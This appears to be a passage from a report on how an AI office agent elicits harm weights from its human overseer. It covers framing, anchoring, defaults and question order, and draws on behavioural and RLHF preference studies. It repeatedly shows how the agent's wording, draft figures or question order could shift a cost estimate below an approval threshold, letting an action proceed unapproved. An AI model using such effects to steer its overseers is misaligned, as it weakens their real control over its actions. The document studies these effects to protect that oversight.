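The strongest evidence on wording compares harm caused with harm prevented, but nearly all of it comes from choices between a sure thing and a gamble. Weights depend on exchange rates between different harms, for which the evidence is more indirect. According to prospect theory, people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so an hour should seem more valuable when the agent describes it as lost rather than saved. Suppose the manager would spend $2,000 to save 40 hours, but says that losing 40 hours is as bad as misspending $3,000. An hour is then worth $50 or $75, depending on the wording, and the archive move comes to $800 or $1,050.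 The agent would ask for approval only if it had used the second wording.

*Psychology of Preferences* reports that people tend to regret a loss more when it resulted from something they did than from something they failed to do. McDonald and colleagues also cite an experiment with runaway-trolley dilemmas, in which more people agreed to act when the options mentioned saving people than when they mentioned killing them. Neither finding measures how wording changes the weight someone gives a harm. A manager may also have good reason to weigh harms from action and inaction differently, for example because staff can anticipate what the agent does more easily than what it forgets. When the agent asks how bad it would be to lose the folder, it should not mention its own part in the loss.

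Experiments on risk communication have found that a count, such as 20 people in 100, can seem more alarming than the equivalent percentage. This is a reason for caution, but the disease problem and its many variants can't confirm that the effect extends to weights, because they usually state the harm as a count in both versions. Stating both figures, as in "20 of the 1,000 records (2%)", adds a few words, but the manager then doesn't have to remember the range.

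The evidence about where a probability appears in the sentence is more direct. In a variant of the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman told people that lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, which had a 10% chance. If it did, 75 people would certainly die under one programme, and under the other there was an 80% chance that 100 would die. The overall risks were therefore a 10% chance of 75 deaths and an 8% chance of 100. People chose as if the 75 deaths were certain, apparently ignoring the 90% chance that nobody would die. An agent that writes "if the sharing setting is wrong, every record will be exposed" may likewise lead a manager to ignore the chance that the setting is right. It should state the overall 2% chance in the same sentence as the leak.

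The reason to ask about a year's total is that people can miss a better option when they judge decisions one at a time. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices on one page. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In total, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When the researchers showed the combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them picked the better one.

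This is strong evidence that people often fail to add up separate decisions, and a version with real payoffs gave a similar pattern. It doesn't measure how much a yearly figure would change a weight. For the office agent, the difference could be large. At $75 an hour, six lost minutes come to $7.50, which few managers would want to hear about, but the yearly total of 25 hours comes to $1,875. If the agent expects to make 20 moves like the archive move in a year, each with an independent 2% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%. If the agent expects to repeat an action, the manager should see the figures for both the single action and the year.

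Naming a victim may also bias the overseers' answers. People often give more to help one identified person than to help someone they know only as a statistic, an effect best known from research on charitable donations. Donating is a different task from weighing a leak against lost work, so the finding supports only a modest precaution. The agent should leave names out when it asks about a typical record. If a record deserves more protection than others, as a medical note might, the agent can describe what it contains.

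### Changing only the question

Participants in these experiments answered questions about policies and money. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether wording affects how people judge an AI agent's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train an AI system on people's choices between examples of what it does. The training method relies on an assumption about what people compare when they choose. They might compare the rewards earned in each example, or how close each one came to the best possible decisions.

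Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a simple game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. The van loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. After learning the rules, participants compared pairs of short paths. Heading for the destination is the better decision, even though turning aside for coins may score more immediately.

All participants received the same lessons, and only the question differed between groups. The neutral group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people, and each person labelled up to 50 pairs.

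Asking about immediate outcomes clearly shifted people's choices. They chose the path with the higher immediate score 65.2% of the time, compared with 54.8% under the neutral question. Asking about decision-making had no detectable effect. People chose the better-played path 68.7% of the time, compared with 69.9% under the neutral question, perhaps because they were already judging decisions without prompting. Wording influenced choices less than instruction did. In a separate experiment, teaching people to choose by immediate score raised the share of choices that matched the higher immediate score from 53.7% to 75.5%.

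The researchers then added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, with ten people in each group. The decision-making question again produced no significant shift, and the match fell from 65.9% to 61.2%. The researchers intended a new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people consider the points earned and where the van ended up. It didn't significantly increase agreement with that standard, but by one measure it unintentionally moved answers towards judging the quality of the decisions.

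These experiments are small, and the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the first one for failing comprehension or attention checks. The significance tests also treat every answer as a separate observation, although each group had only nine or ten people, so the one clear effect is probably less certain than it looks. Still, the tunnel result gives an agent reason not to assume that a reworded question will move people in the direction its designer expects.

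### Expression or values

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they change how people express their preferences without changing what people value. This is plausible within the game. The rules fixed the value of every coin and move, so a participant could consistently say that one path had the better immediate outcome and the other showed better decision-making. The two questions are about different things, so they are not frames in the strict sense, and different answers need not be a distortion.

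But the experiment doesn't test the claim directly. The researchers could have done so by asking everyone the neutral question again afterwards. If the groups then agreed, the wording had changed only the earlier answers. If they still differed, the wording might have changed what people cared about, or people might have been trying to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

In the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 for people who had learned to judge by the best final score still possible, and 4.2 for those who had learned to judge by the score so far. Many in the second group apparently followed a rule they only half accepted. This gives some support to the claim that their values hadn't changed, but it also means that their answers had become a worse guide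 to what they thought was better.

The defence is harder to apply to the office manager, who has never learned a fixed number of points for a lost hour. If the manager works out a weight while answering, a question that draws attention to immediate outcomes may help create that weight as well as elicit it.

The agent can still use the distinction between outcomes and decisions. Suppose one assistant moved a folder without a backup and nothing went wrong, while another spent two hours making a backup that nobody needed. The first had the better outcome, but many managers would say the second made the better decision. To calculate weights, the agent needs to know how bad each outcome is, because it multiplies by the probability in a separate step. If it asks which decision was worse, the manager will probably consider the chance of failure, and the agent will then count that chance twice.

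### What the overseer thinks the agent can do

People's answers may also depend on how competent they think the agent is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves. Someone who overestimates the car may therefore teach it to take the short road.

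They simulated this problem on a small grid with cliffs, using artificial preferences. When the agent made no random moves, preferences based on that correct assumption gave it an average score of 7.92, and preferences based on the assumption that it moved at random half the time gave it 3.47. When the agent did move at random half the time, the correct assumption gave −7.36 and the assumption of perfect control gave −8.45. But an agent that moved at random a tenth of the time scored higher with preferences based on perfect control than with preferences based on the correct assumption.

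In one experiment, one group first watched a simulated car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one faster and one more cautious clip in each pair. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe video. The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the person who saw the crash has the stronger preference for caution is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person does.

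The group without a video did not differ significantly from either group that watched one, so the experiment doesn't show which video changed people's answers. The analysis also covered only 46 people in each group, out of 259 who took part, and used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

Such a change is reasonable if the video gives a fair picture of the car. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about a system's known limits and showing them how it currently behaves. An office manager who has just watched the agent break 50 links has good reason to want more say over its next move. In the loss score, though, this information belongs in the estimated chance of failure. An hour of lost work is no worse because a clumsy agent caused it, unless the manager decides the cause should count. The agent can separate how bad a harm is from how likely it is by writing, "Suppose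 the staff have already lost 40 hours," before it asks how bad that is.

### Stating both sides

The agent could try to avoid framing by giving both descriptions at once. Suppose the staff will lose 40 hours to a fault in the client archive unless the agent repairs it, and the agent asks the manager which of two repairs to use.

| Wording | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | The staff will save 10 hours. | There is a 1 in 4 chance that the staff will save all 40 hours and a 3 in 4 chance that they will save none. |
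| Hours lost | The staff will lose 30 hours. | There is a 1 in 4 chance that the staff will lose no hours and a 3 in 4 chance that they will lose all 40. |
| Both | The staff will lose 30 hours and save 10. | There is a 1 in 4 chance that the staff will lose no hours and save all 40, and a 3 in 4 chance that they will lose all 40 and save none. |

Each repair has an expected loss of 30 hours, or $2,250, so the agent gives them the same score. If managers respond as people did in the disease problem, they will choose repair A more often under the first wording than under the second.

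In Gaines's experiment, more people chose the certain option when the wording stated both deaths and lives saved than when it stated only one of them. The evidence for a difference from the "deaths" wording was strong, but the evidence for a difference from the "saved" wording was weak. The combined wording seems to have acted as a third frame rather than giving a result between the other two, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that stating both sides cancels out the framing. This is one result, from a study in which the usual framing effect didn't appear, so it may not hold elsewhere.

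Even if stating both sides doesn't make the question neutral, the manager doesn't have to work out the missing half and can see that nothing has been left out. But it makes the question longer, and the agent must still decide which half to put first.

When the agent asks for weights, consistent wording may matter more than neutral wording. If describing harms as losses made each one seem 20% worse, swing ratings of 100 for records, 60 for hours and 40 for money would become 120, 72 and 48, and the weights would still be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the agent used the stronger wording only for hours, the ratings would be 100, 72 and 40. An hour would then seem to be worth $90 instead of $75, and the archive move would come to $1,200. The agent should therefore describe every harm as a loss. This works only to the extent that the wording affects all the harms equally, which the agent can't assume.

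Consistent wording doesn't solve the problem with the two repairs, because the wording itself can change which one the manager prefers. For that choice, the agent should state both sides and record the exact question it asked. If the manager chooses repair A under one wording and repair B under another, the agent still doesn't know whether it may take a risk with the staff's time, and it should ask again before doing so.

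## Setting starting values and suggested answers

An agent that describes every harm fairly can still distort the answers by putting a number on the form, because the number can act as an anchor. The number might be the starting position of a slider, the 100 points that swing weighting gives to the most important harm, or a draft weight the agent has worked out to save the manager time.

### How an anchor works

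The classic explanation is that people start from the number in front of them, adjust it towards an answer that seems right, and stop too soon. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation of SMART, Swing, and best-worst method*, describe an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. People who had seen the wheel stop at 10 typically answered 25%, and those who had seen it stop at 65 typically answered 45%. The gap between the answers was about 36% of the gap between the anchors, compared with a third in the slider example.

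People can also anchor on their own partial calculations. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, recount how Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. People probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, but not nearly far enough.

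Other psychologists think an anchor works by bringing matching facts to mind. Rezaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people considered whether the average new car cost more or less than 40,000 marks, and then thought of expensive makes more quickly than cheap ones. Similarly, a draft value of $150 for a lost hour might remind the office manager of the afternoon when the firm lost a client because of a delay.

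*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* argues that psychologists should discard the current version of the adjustment explanation. Anchoring disappeared in two of its studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two answers. The remedy for anchoring depends on its cause. More time and effort should help a manager who stops adjusting too soon, but a manager who has thought only of expensive delays needs a reason to think of cheap ones.

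### Orderly answers from an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing they might have to buy something at that price.

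Students with numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one, so they knew which product they preferred but apparently not what it was worth to them.

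In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant noise. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. When they later named the smallest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths, the 10-cent group asked for an average of 40 cents and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. People who had seen neither figure asked for 44 cents. The gap did not close over nine rounds, although everyone kept hearing the noise and seeing the same range of possible payments. All three groups asked for more money for longer noises, and in the same proportions.

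Bidding against other people did not remove the effect of the starting value either. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which groups of six to eight people competed to be paid for listening to noises. The average payment was 8 cents per noise in groups that had started from 10 cents, and 59 cents in groups that had started from a dollar. Bids within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the two kinds of group remained. So if an agent shows three overseers the same draft weights and they give similar answers, their agreement may come from the draft.

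A manager's answers could likewise be consistent with each other even if the agent's first question anchored them. For example, opening with a very low price for lost time might halve the dollar values the manager gives for both hours and records, while opening with a very high price might raise both by half.

| | Low anchor | No anchor | High anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a lost hour | $37.50 | $75 | $112.50 |
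| Value of an exposed record | $2.50 | $5 | $7.50 |
| Records as bad as one lost hour | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Archive move | $625 | $1,050 | $1,475 |

In each column, the manager could say directly that one lost hour is as bad as 15 exposed records, and the agent's consistency check would pass. But with the low anchor, the archive move falls well under the $1,000 limit and goes ahead without approval. One anchor can shift all the answers together, so they can be consistent and still be biased. The agent can detect this only by comparing answers that began from different starting values.

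### How strong the effect is

Later studies suggest that the first results overstated the effect on prices. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that anchoring has replicated well for factual estimates, including in a Many Labs project, but studies of preferences have given inconsistent results. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices in *Anchoring in Economics* and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports. The effect was larger when the anchor was not a random number, and smaller when the anchor had little to do with the item being valued.

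*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of the wider literature, found that the anchoring effect remains large after correcting for extensive publication bias. It found a weaker effect, or none, when the anchor was a random number or on a different scale from the answer. It also linked financial incentives to a weaker effect, whereas the review of price studies found that they made no clear difference.

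These reviews give more reason to worry about an agent's draft weight than the social security experiment does, because the draft weight is not random and is on the same scale as the overseer's answer. Some of the draft's influence could be reasonable. A manager might follow it because the agent has read the firm's payroll and past invoices. Those records contain information about the cost of lost time, but much less about how bad it would be to expose a customer's address.

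In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that existing measures of a person's susceptibility are not dependable. The agent therefore can't rely on measuring how strongly anchors affect this manager and subtracting the effect. It is safer to ask in a way that limits the anchor's influence.

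### Points that start from 10 or 100

Some weighting methods have a built-in anchor, such as the 10 points SMART gives the least important harm or the 100 points swing weighting gives the most important. Rezaei and colleagues asked 146 university students in Tehran to weight the cost, time, environmental effect and comfort of public transport using both methods, in random order. About 55% gave scores below 50 in SMART, compared with 17% in swing weighting.

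The students also used Rezaei's earlier best-worst method, which has an anchor at each end. In the office, the manager would name records as the most important harm and money as the least. The manager would then rate from 1 to 9 how much more important records are than each of the other harms, and how much more important each of the other harms is than money. A computer finds the weights that fit both sets of answers most closely. For example, the manager might say that records are 2 times as important as hours and 3 times as important as money, and that hours are 2 times as important as money. These answers conflict slightly, since the two 2s imply that records are 4 times as important as money, not 3. The best fit is 0.54 for records, 0.29 for hours and 0.17 for money.

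The table gives the average weights for the 84 students who named the same most and least important attributes under all three methods.

| Method | Most important | Second | Third | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.425 | 0.304 | 0.207 | 0.065 |
| Swing weighting | 0.367 | 0.292 | 0.222 | 0.119 |
| Best-worst method | 0.555 | 0.240 | 0.144 | 0.061 |

The difference between SMART and swing weighting is good evidence that the starting number affects the weights. In swing weighting, the scores bunched just below 100, and the least important attribute got almost twice as much weight as it did in SMART.

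It is less clear that the best-worst method fixed the problem. Rezaei and colleagues argue that SMART and swing weighting both make weights too equal, so a method that spreads them further apart should be less biased. But nobody knows the students' true weights, and the researchers accept that the best-worst method might spread them too far. If it does, its scale from 1 to 9 is a plausible cause, as it was with the analytic hierarchy process. The manager also can't express some weights exactly, because the scale only allows whole numbers. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 require ratios of about 1.7, 2.5 and 1.5.

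### The starting point of a curve

Anchors can also change the curve that shows how badness rises along a scale. To draw the curve, an analyst looks for the level that splits the range into two equally important steps, often by proposing a level and asking the person to correct it. In their 2025 experiment, Sun and colleagues asked 320 people about renting a flat. One group first judged whether a fall in rent from €1,500 to €1,340 mattered more or less than a fall from €1,340 to €700. They then repeated the comparison with €1,180 in place of €1,340, and finally named their own halfway point. Another group was shown €860 and €1,020, two groups saw a low and a high figure in opposite orders, and a fifth saw none.

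The average halfway points appear below as shares of the range, measured from the best level.

| Starting values | Rent | Commuting distance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| High | 0.49 | 0.45 |

High starting values gave significantly higher halfway points than low ones for both attributes. Sun and colleagues conclude that all three remedies work about equally well. For rent, the remedies' averages fell between the high-start and low-start results, but for commuting distance they were all close to the low-start result. The remedies made answers less extreme than a high start did, but may not have made them neutral.

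The experiment also partly tested accuracy. Participants had earlier described a flat that they considered exactly as good as two others, each with a score of 0.5. If their curves were right, this flat should also have scored 0.5. It averaged 0.52 with low starting values, 0.54 with none and 0.59 with high ones. Low starting values came closest, perhaps because they offset some other error, so the blank form was not clearly the most accurate.

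In the office, the same shift would put the halfway point for a leak at 420 records after a low start and 490 after a high one. Suppose exposing all 1,000 records is as bad as losing $5,000, and badness rises evenly up to the halfway point. An action certain to expose 180 records would then be as bad as losing $1,071 after the low start and $918 after the high one, and the agent would ask for approval only in the first case. The archive move would score the same either way, because each of its possible losses covers a whole range.

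The usual method includes a check that the person's points along the curve agree with one another. Sun and colleagues point out that this check can miss an anchor that shifted all the points in the same direction, as with the consistent dollar values above.

### Trade-offs in both directions

A trade-off question can have an anchor even when nobody proposes an answer, because the person has to start adjusting from somewhere. When the agent asks how many exposed records would be as bad as 40 lost hours, the manager probably counts up from zero. If the manager stops too soon and says 500 instead of 600, the answer understates how bad the lost hours are.

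The direction of the error depends on which harm the manager adjusts, and so on the choice of reference attribute, the one the manager compares everything else with. Suppose the agent asks instead how many lost hours would be as bad as wasting $2,000. The manager counts up from zero hours and may stop at 22, when the unanchored answer is about 27. Matching the $2,000 with too few hours gives each lost hour too much weight.

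Sun and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 336 people choosing a flat by its rent, commuting distance and distance from the shops. Everyone compared the attributes in both directions, and the researchers combined the answers with the best-worst tradeoff method, which works like the best-worst method but uses trade-off answers instead of a 1-to-9 scale.

| Comparisons | Most important | Middle | Least important |
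|---|---|---|---|
| With the most important attribute | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| With the least important attribute | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

As Sun and colleagues had predicted, the middle attribute received less weight when people compared it with the most important one. The weights differed by 0.059 on average, but by 0.655 for one person. The researchers also used each person's answers to rank sets of five imaginary flats. On average, the rankings from the two directions of comparison disagreed on the order of about 15% of the pairs of flats.

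For the office, suppose that anchoring lowers the ratio of lost work to records from 0.60 to 0.50 in one direction, and the ratio of money to lost work from 0.67 to 0.55 in the other. The ratio of money to records appears in both directions and stays at 0.40. Comparing with records gives lost work a weight of

0.50 / (1 + 0.50 + 0.40) = 0.263

Comparing with money gives

(1 / 0.55) / (1 + 1 / 0.55 + 1 / 0.40) = 0.342

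The combined method looks for weights whose ratios come as close as possible to all three answers.

| Comparisons | Records | Hours | Money | Value of a lost hour | Archive move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchoring | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | $75 | $1,050 |
| With records | 0.526 | 0.263 | 0.211 | $62.50 | $925 |
| With money | 0.470 | 0.342 | 0.188 | $91 | $1,209 |
| Both | 0.517 | 0.295 | 0.188 | $78 | $1,095 |

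Combining the directions brings the weight on hours close to 0.30, and the agent correctly asks about the archive move. The weight on money stays at 0.188. With exactly three attributes, the combined method always gives the least important one the same weight as the comparison with that attribute does, so it can't correct the weight on money. This is also why 0.116 appears twice in the experimental results.

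The experiment provides stronger evidence that the bias exists than that combining the two sets of answers removes it. The combined weights for the most important and middle attributes fell between the two extremes, but a method that compromises between two sets of answers will tend to do that whether or not it removes a bias. For the most important attribute, the combined weight differed significantly from the one-directional weight of 0.592 in one statistical test but not in another. The method also can't detect an error that both directions share. If the manager said that 350 records were as bad as wasting $2,000, when the unanchored answer was 400, both sets of weights would contain the error.

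Asking in the extra direction adds few questions when the list is short. Three harms need three questions instead of two, but ten need 17 instead of nine. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the method still helps when people make that many comparisons. For the office agent, one more question seems worthwhile, and a gap as large as the one between 0.263 and 0.342 would be a reason not to rely on either weight.

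### Drafts, defaults and recommendations

An agent can save the manager most of this work by filling in the form itself. It might suggest a value for each harm, preselect one of several options, or label an answer as recommended. None of the weighting experiments had an AI system propose the answers. The 2025 study is close, since an analyst proposed a level and people corrected it. Sun and colleagues advise analysts to avoid unnecessary starting points, and they say the same applies to decision-support software.

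Suppose the agent uses payroll records to draft a value of $45 for a lost hour. The agent is being honest, but the figure leaves out the cost to customers who are kept waiting. If the manager would have said $75 without a draft, and the draft moves the answer a third of the way towards $45, the manager will say $65. The archive move then comes to $950 and goes ahead. Any draft below $60 would have the same effect.

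A default can affect the answer more than an anchor can, because the manager can accept it by doing nothing. A manager who leaves $45 in the box and clicks "approve" brings the archive move down to $750. The agent can't tell whether the manager agreed with the figure, didn't know, or was in a hurry. Given Goldin and Reck's pension data, it also can't assume that managers who keep a default want the same things as those who change it.

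A label such as "recommended" might add to the effect if the manager trusts the agent, which is the automation bias that IMDA warns about. It might also make a suspicious manager move further from the suggestion. A recommendation can be useful for facts such as hourly pay, but the agent has little basis for suggesting an answer about the manager's own values unless it is repeating what the manager has said or done before.

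### When to show a number

The simplest precaution is to leave the box empty and remove the starting position from any slider. This stops the agent's number from influencing the answer, but the manager may still start from zero, the end of the range or a remembered figure. In the noise experiment, people who had seen no figure asked for almost as little as those who had seen the low one, so a blank form may not give an answer halfway between two anchored ones.

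The agent could instead show the manager a low draft and a high draft, then average the two answers. With the same pull of one third, a draft of $25 would lead the manager to say about $58, and one of $150 would lead to $100. The average is $79, close to the unanchored $75. But if the agent had paired $25 with $85, the average would have been $68, and the archive move would have gone ahead at $983. Averaging removes the effect of choosing one side, but the answer is still pulled towards the midpoint of the two drafts, and the agent chose both. Sun and colleagues also warn that people may overcorrect if a counter-anchor looks implausible.

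The agent can also ask the manager for a value, record it, and only then show its own estimate and the facts behind it. An experiment by Ariely and colleagues gives some indirect support for this order. In it, 44 people considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for listening to three different noises, either in that order or in reverse. After the third noise, those who had begun with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average and those who had begun with 90 asked for 63, even though the most recent figure should have pulled each group the other way. A first answer seems to make people less responsive to later numbers. Asking first could also make a manager defend a bad answer, and the experiment didn't test first answers given without an anchor.

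The times below are rough estimates for three harms.

| Approach | Manager's time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a draft | 1 minute | The manager may accept it without forming a view |
| Fill in a blank form | 5 minutes | The manager still starts from somewhere |
| Respond to two opposite drafts | 6 minutes | The agent chooses the midpoint |
| Answer, then see the agent's estimate | 6 minutes | The manager may cling to the first answer |

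For three harms, a draft saves about four minutes compared with a blank form, which is worth $5 at $75 an hour. That saving is too small to justify a draft if it lets the agent make the archive move without approval. Drafts are easier to justify when the list is long. Fifteen harms would need 14 trade-off questions, or about 35 minutes at the same pace, and a tired manager may answer the last few carelessly. The agent could then use a blank form for the few harms that contribute most to its usual scores and offer drafts for the rest. If a minor harm typically adds $30 to a score, an error of a third changes the total by only $10.

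The office agent should ask before showing its estimate. If it shows the payroll figure of $45, it should also ask what the figure leaves out, since Sun and colleagues report that thinking about why an anchor might be wrong reduces its effect. Suppose the manager lowers the value of an hour from $75 to $60 and explains that staff can usually do other work while someone repairs the links. The agent should use $60, which brings the archive move to $900. If the manager makes the same change without a reason, the agent should keep both values and ask about the move.

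## Ordering the questions and choosing the next one

Even if the agent leaves every box empty and shows no estimate, it has to ask about one harm before another. A question about last month's broken links may leave the manager thinking about delays when the next question is about money. The manager could then give different weights if the same form were in a different order.

### How one question affects the next

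An earlier question can make respondents think of something they would not otherwise have considered. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 78% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the United States, compared with 88% of those who had just answered a question about how George W. Bush was doing as president.

An earlier question can also set a standard of comparison. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes a telephone survey of 1,699 adults in Oregon and Idaho, in which answers about the state's economy changed when a similar question about the local economy came first. People may have compared the two, or left their own area out of the second answer because they had already covered it. A manager who has just rated hours lost in the accounts team may leave that team out when rating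 hours lost across the firm.

Some people try to be consistent, so a manager who has called a leak worse than losing 40 hours may feel obliged to call it worse than wasting $2,000 too. A related norm, evenhandedness, leads people to treat two parties alike once they have thought about both. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020) tested one order effect attributed to this norm and another attributed to contrast or subtraction in surveys of 25,640 people in 12 countries, and found that these effects also occur outside the United States.

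Long questionnaires also tire people. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys that varied the order of two possible answers. When the order mattered, people mostly favoured the answer they heard last, and this happened more often after they had been asked many other questions.

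These influences can work against each other, so the direction of an order effect is hard to predict. *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (Moore, 2002) reported four Gallup polls of about 1,000 people each. Half of each sample answered a pair of questions in one order and half in the reverse order. The table shows Moore's percentages as reproduced in *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (Moreira and Wichert, 2017).

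| Opinion | When asked first | When asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton is honest | 50% | 57% |
| Al Gore is honest | 68% | 60% |
| Newt Gingrich is honest | 41% | 33% |
| Bob Dole is honest | 60% | 64% |
| Many or almost all white people dislike black people | 41% | 53% |
| Many or almost all black people dislike white people | 46% | 56% |
| Pete Rose should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 64% | 52% |
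| Joe Jackson should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 45% | 33% |

Clinton and Gore moved closer together, Gingrich and Dole moved apart, both figures on racial hostility rose, and both baseball players lost support. About 500 people answered in each order, so Dole's four-point rise could be chance, but the shifts of 10 or 12 points are too large to be explained by chance.

*Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016) reports the joint answers about Clinton and Gore. About 78% of people gave the same answer for both men, whichever name came first. But 49% trusted both when the poll began with Clinton, and 56% did when it began with Gore, who was more popular. One would expect this if many people carried their first answer over to the second question.

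Seror's (2024) *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* is closer to the agent's problem than these polls because it measured how much weight people gave to different issues, not just their opinions. In the experiment, 469 people in France rated two statements from 0 to 10, one about supporting disadvantaged groups and one about supporting groups that contribute to the economy. They then answered 19 more times with linked sliders that kept them from giving their preferred answer to both. Seror used their compromises to estimate how important each statement was to each person. The estimated importance of the statement about disadvantaged groups was about eight points higher, out of 100, when it came first than when it came second. The order had a weaker effect on people's preferred answers.

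A gap of eight points between the two orders could mean that going first adds about four points. If the same thing happened in the office, and the other two weights stayed in the same proportion to each other, the archive move would come to $1,067 when the agent asked about records first, $1,202 when it asked about hours first and $873 when it asked about money first. The move could go ahead without approval only if the agent asked about money first.

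### Whether experts are immune

Experience may not protect an overseer from order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers, whose training includes comparing moral cases. In one case, flipping a switch diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In another, pushing one person into the boxcar's path saves the five. People were more likely to judge the two actions equivalent if they read about the push first, and the order effects were about as large among philosophers as in two comparison groups.

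The order also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. An agent should therefore be wary of asking a manager to write a general policy straight after a series of specific questions, because the order of those questions may influence the policy.

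A follow-up study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with other graduate degrees. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on these very problems.

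These were hypothetical dilemmas, and philosophers never find out whether they judged one correctly. A manager who approves overtime every week may value an hour of work more consistently, though probably not a leak. The agent should take the same precautions with experts as with anyone else.

### Biases that build up along a chain

An error in one answer to a trade-off question can carry over to the next answer. In the even swaps method, a person comparing two options changes one attribute of an option and adjusts another to compensate, so that the option stays equally good. Once the two options are equal on an attribute, the person can ignore it, and repeating this leaves a simple comparison.

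Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Path Dependence and Biases in the Even Swaps Decision Analysis Method*, found that different sequences of swaps systematically led people to different choices. They traced this path dependence to two biases that accumulate over successive swaps. People give extra weight to the attribute in which they state their answer, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains.

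Suppose the manager values a record at $5 and an hour at $75, but gives answers that are 10% too low. The agent first asks how many lost hours would be as bad as exposing 100 records. The consistent answer is about 6.7, but the manager says 6. The agent then asks how many wasted dollars would be as bad as losing 6 hours, and the manager says $405 instead of $450. Combining the two answers gives a value of $405 for 100 records, which is 19% below the true $500.

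Reversing the second question can cancel the error. If the agent asks how many lost hours would be as bad as wasting $450, the manager says 5.4 instead of 6. That makes an hour worth $83.33, so the 6 hours from the first answer come to $500. Asking for trade-offs in both directions to counter anchoring relies on the same principle.

Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin (2020) proposed several ways to make biases cancel out, including changing the reference point during the process, adding an extra attribute to measure the others against, and restarting partway through with a smaller problem. Their calculations show that these can work when the biases have the expected size and direction. But if the manager's first answer is 10% too low and the second is accurate, reversing the second question won't cancel the error. With three harms, the agent can avoid long chains of comparisons by comparing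 records with money directly.

### Choosing each question from the answers so far

The agent can save the manager time with adaptive questioning, choosing each question based on the answers so far. It starts with candidate sets of weights. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two, and the agent considers them equally likely.

| Candidate | Records | Hours | Money | Value of a record | Value of an hour | Archive move |
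|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $75 set | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | $5 | $75 | $1,050 |
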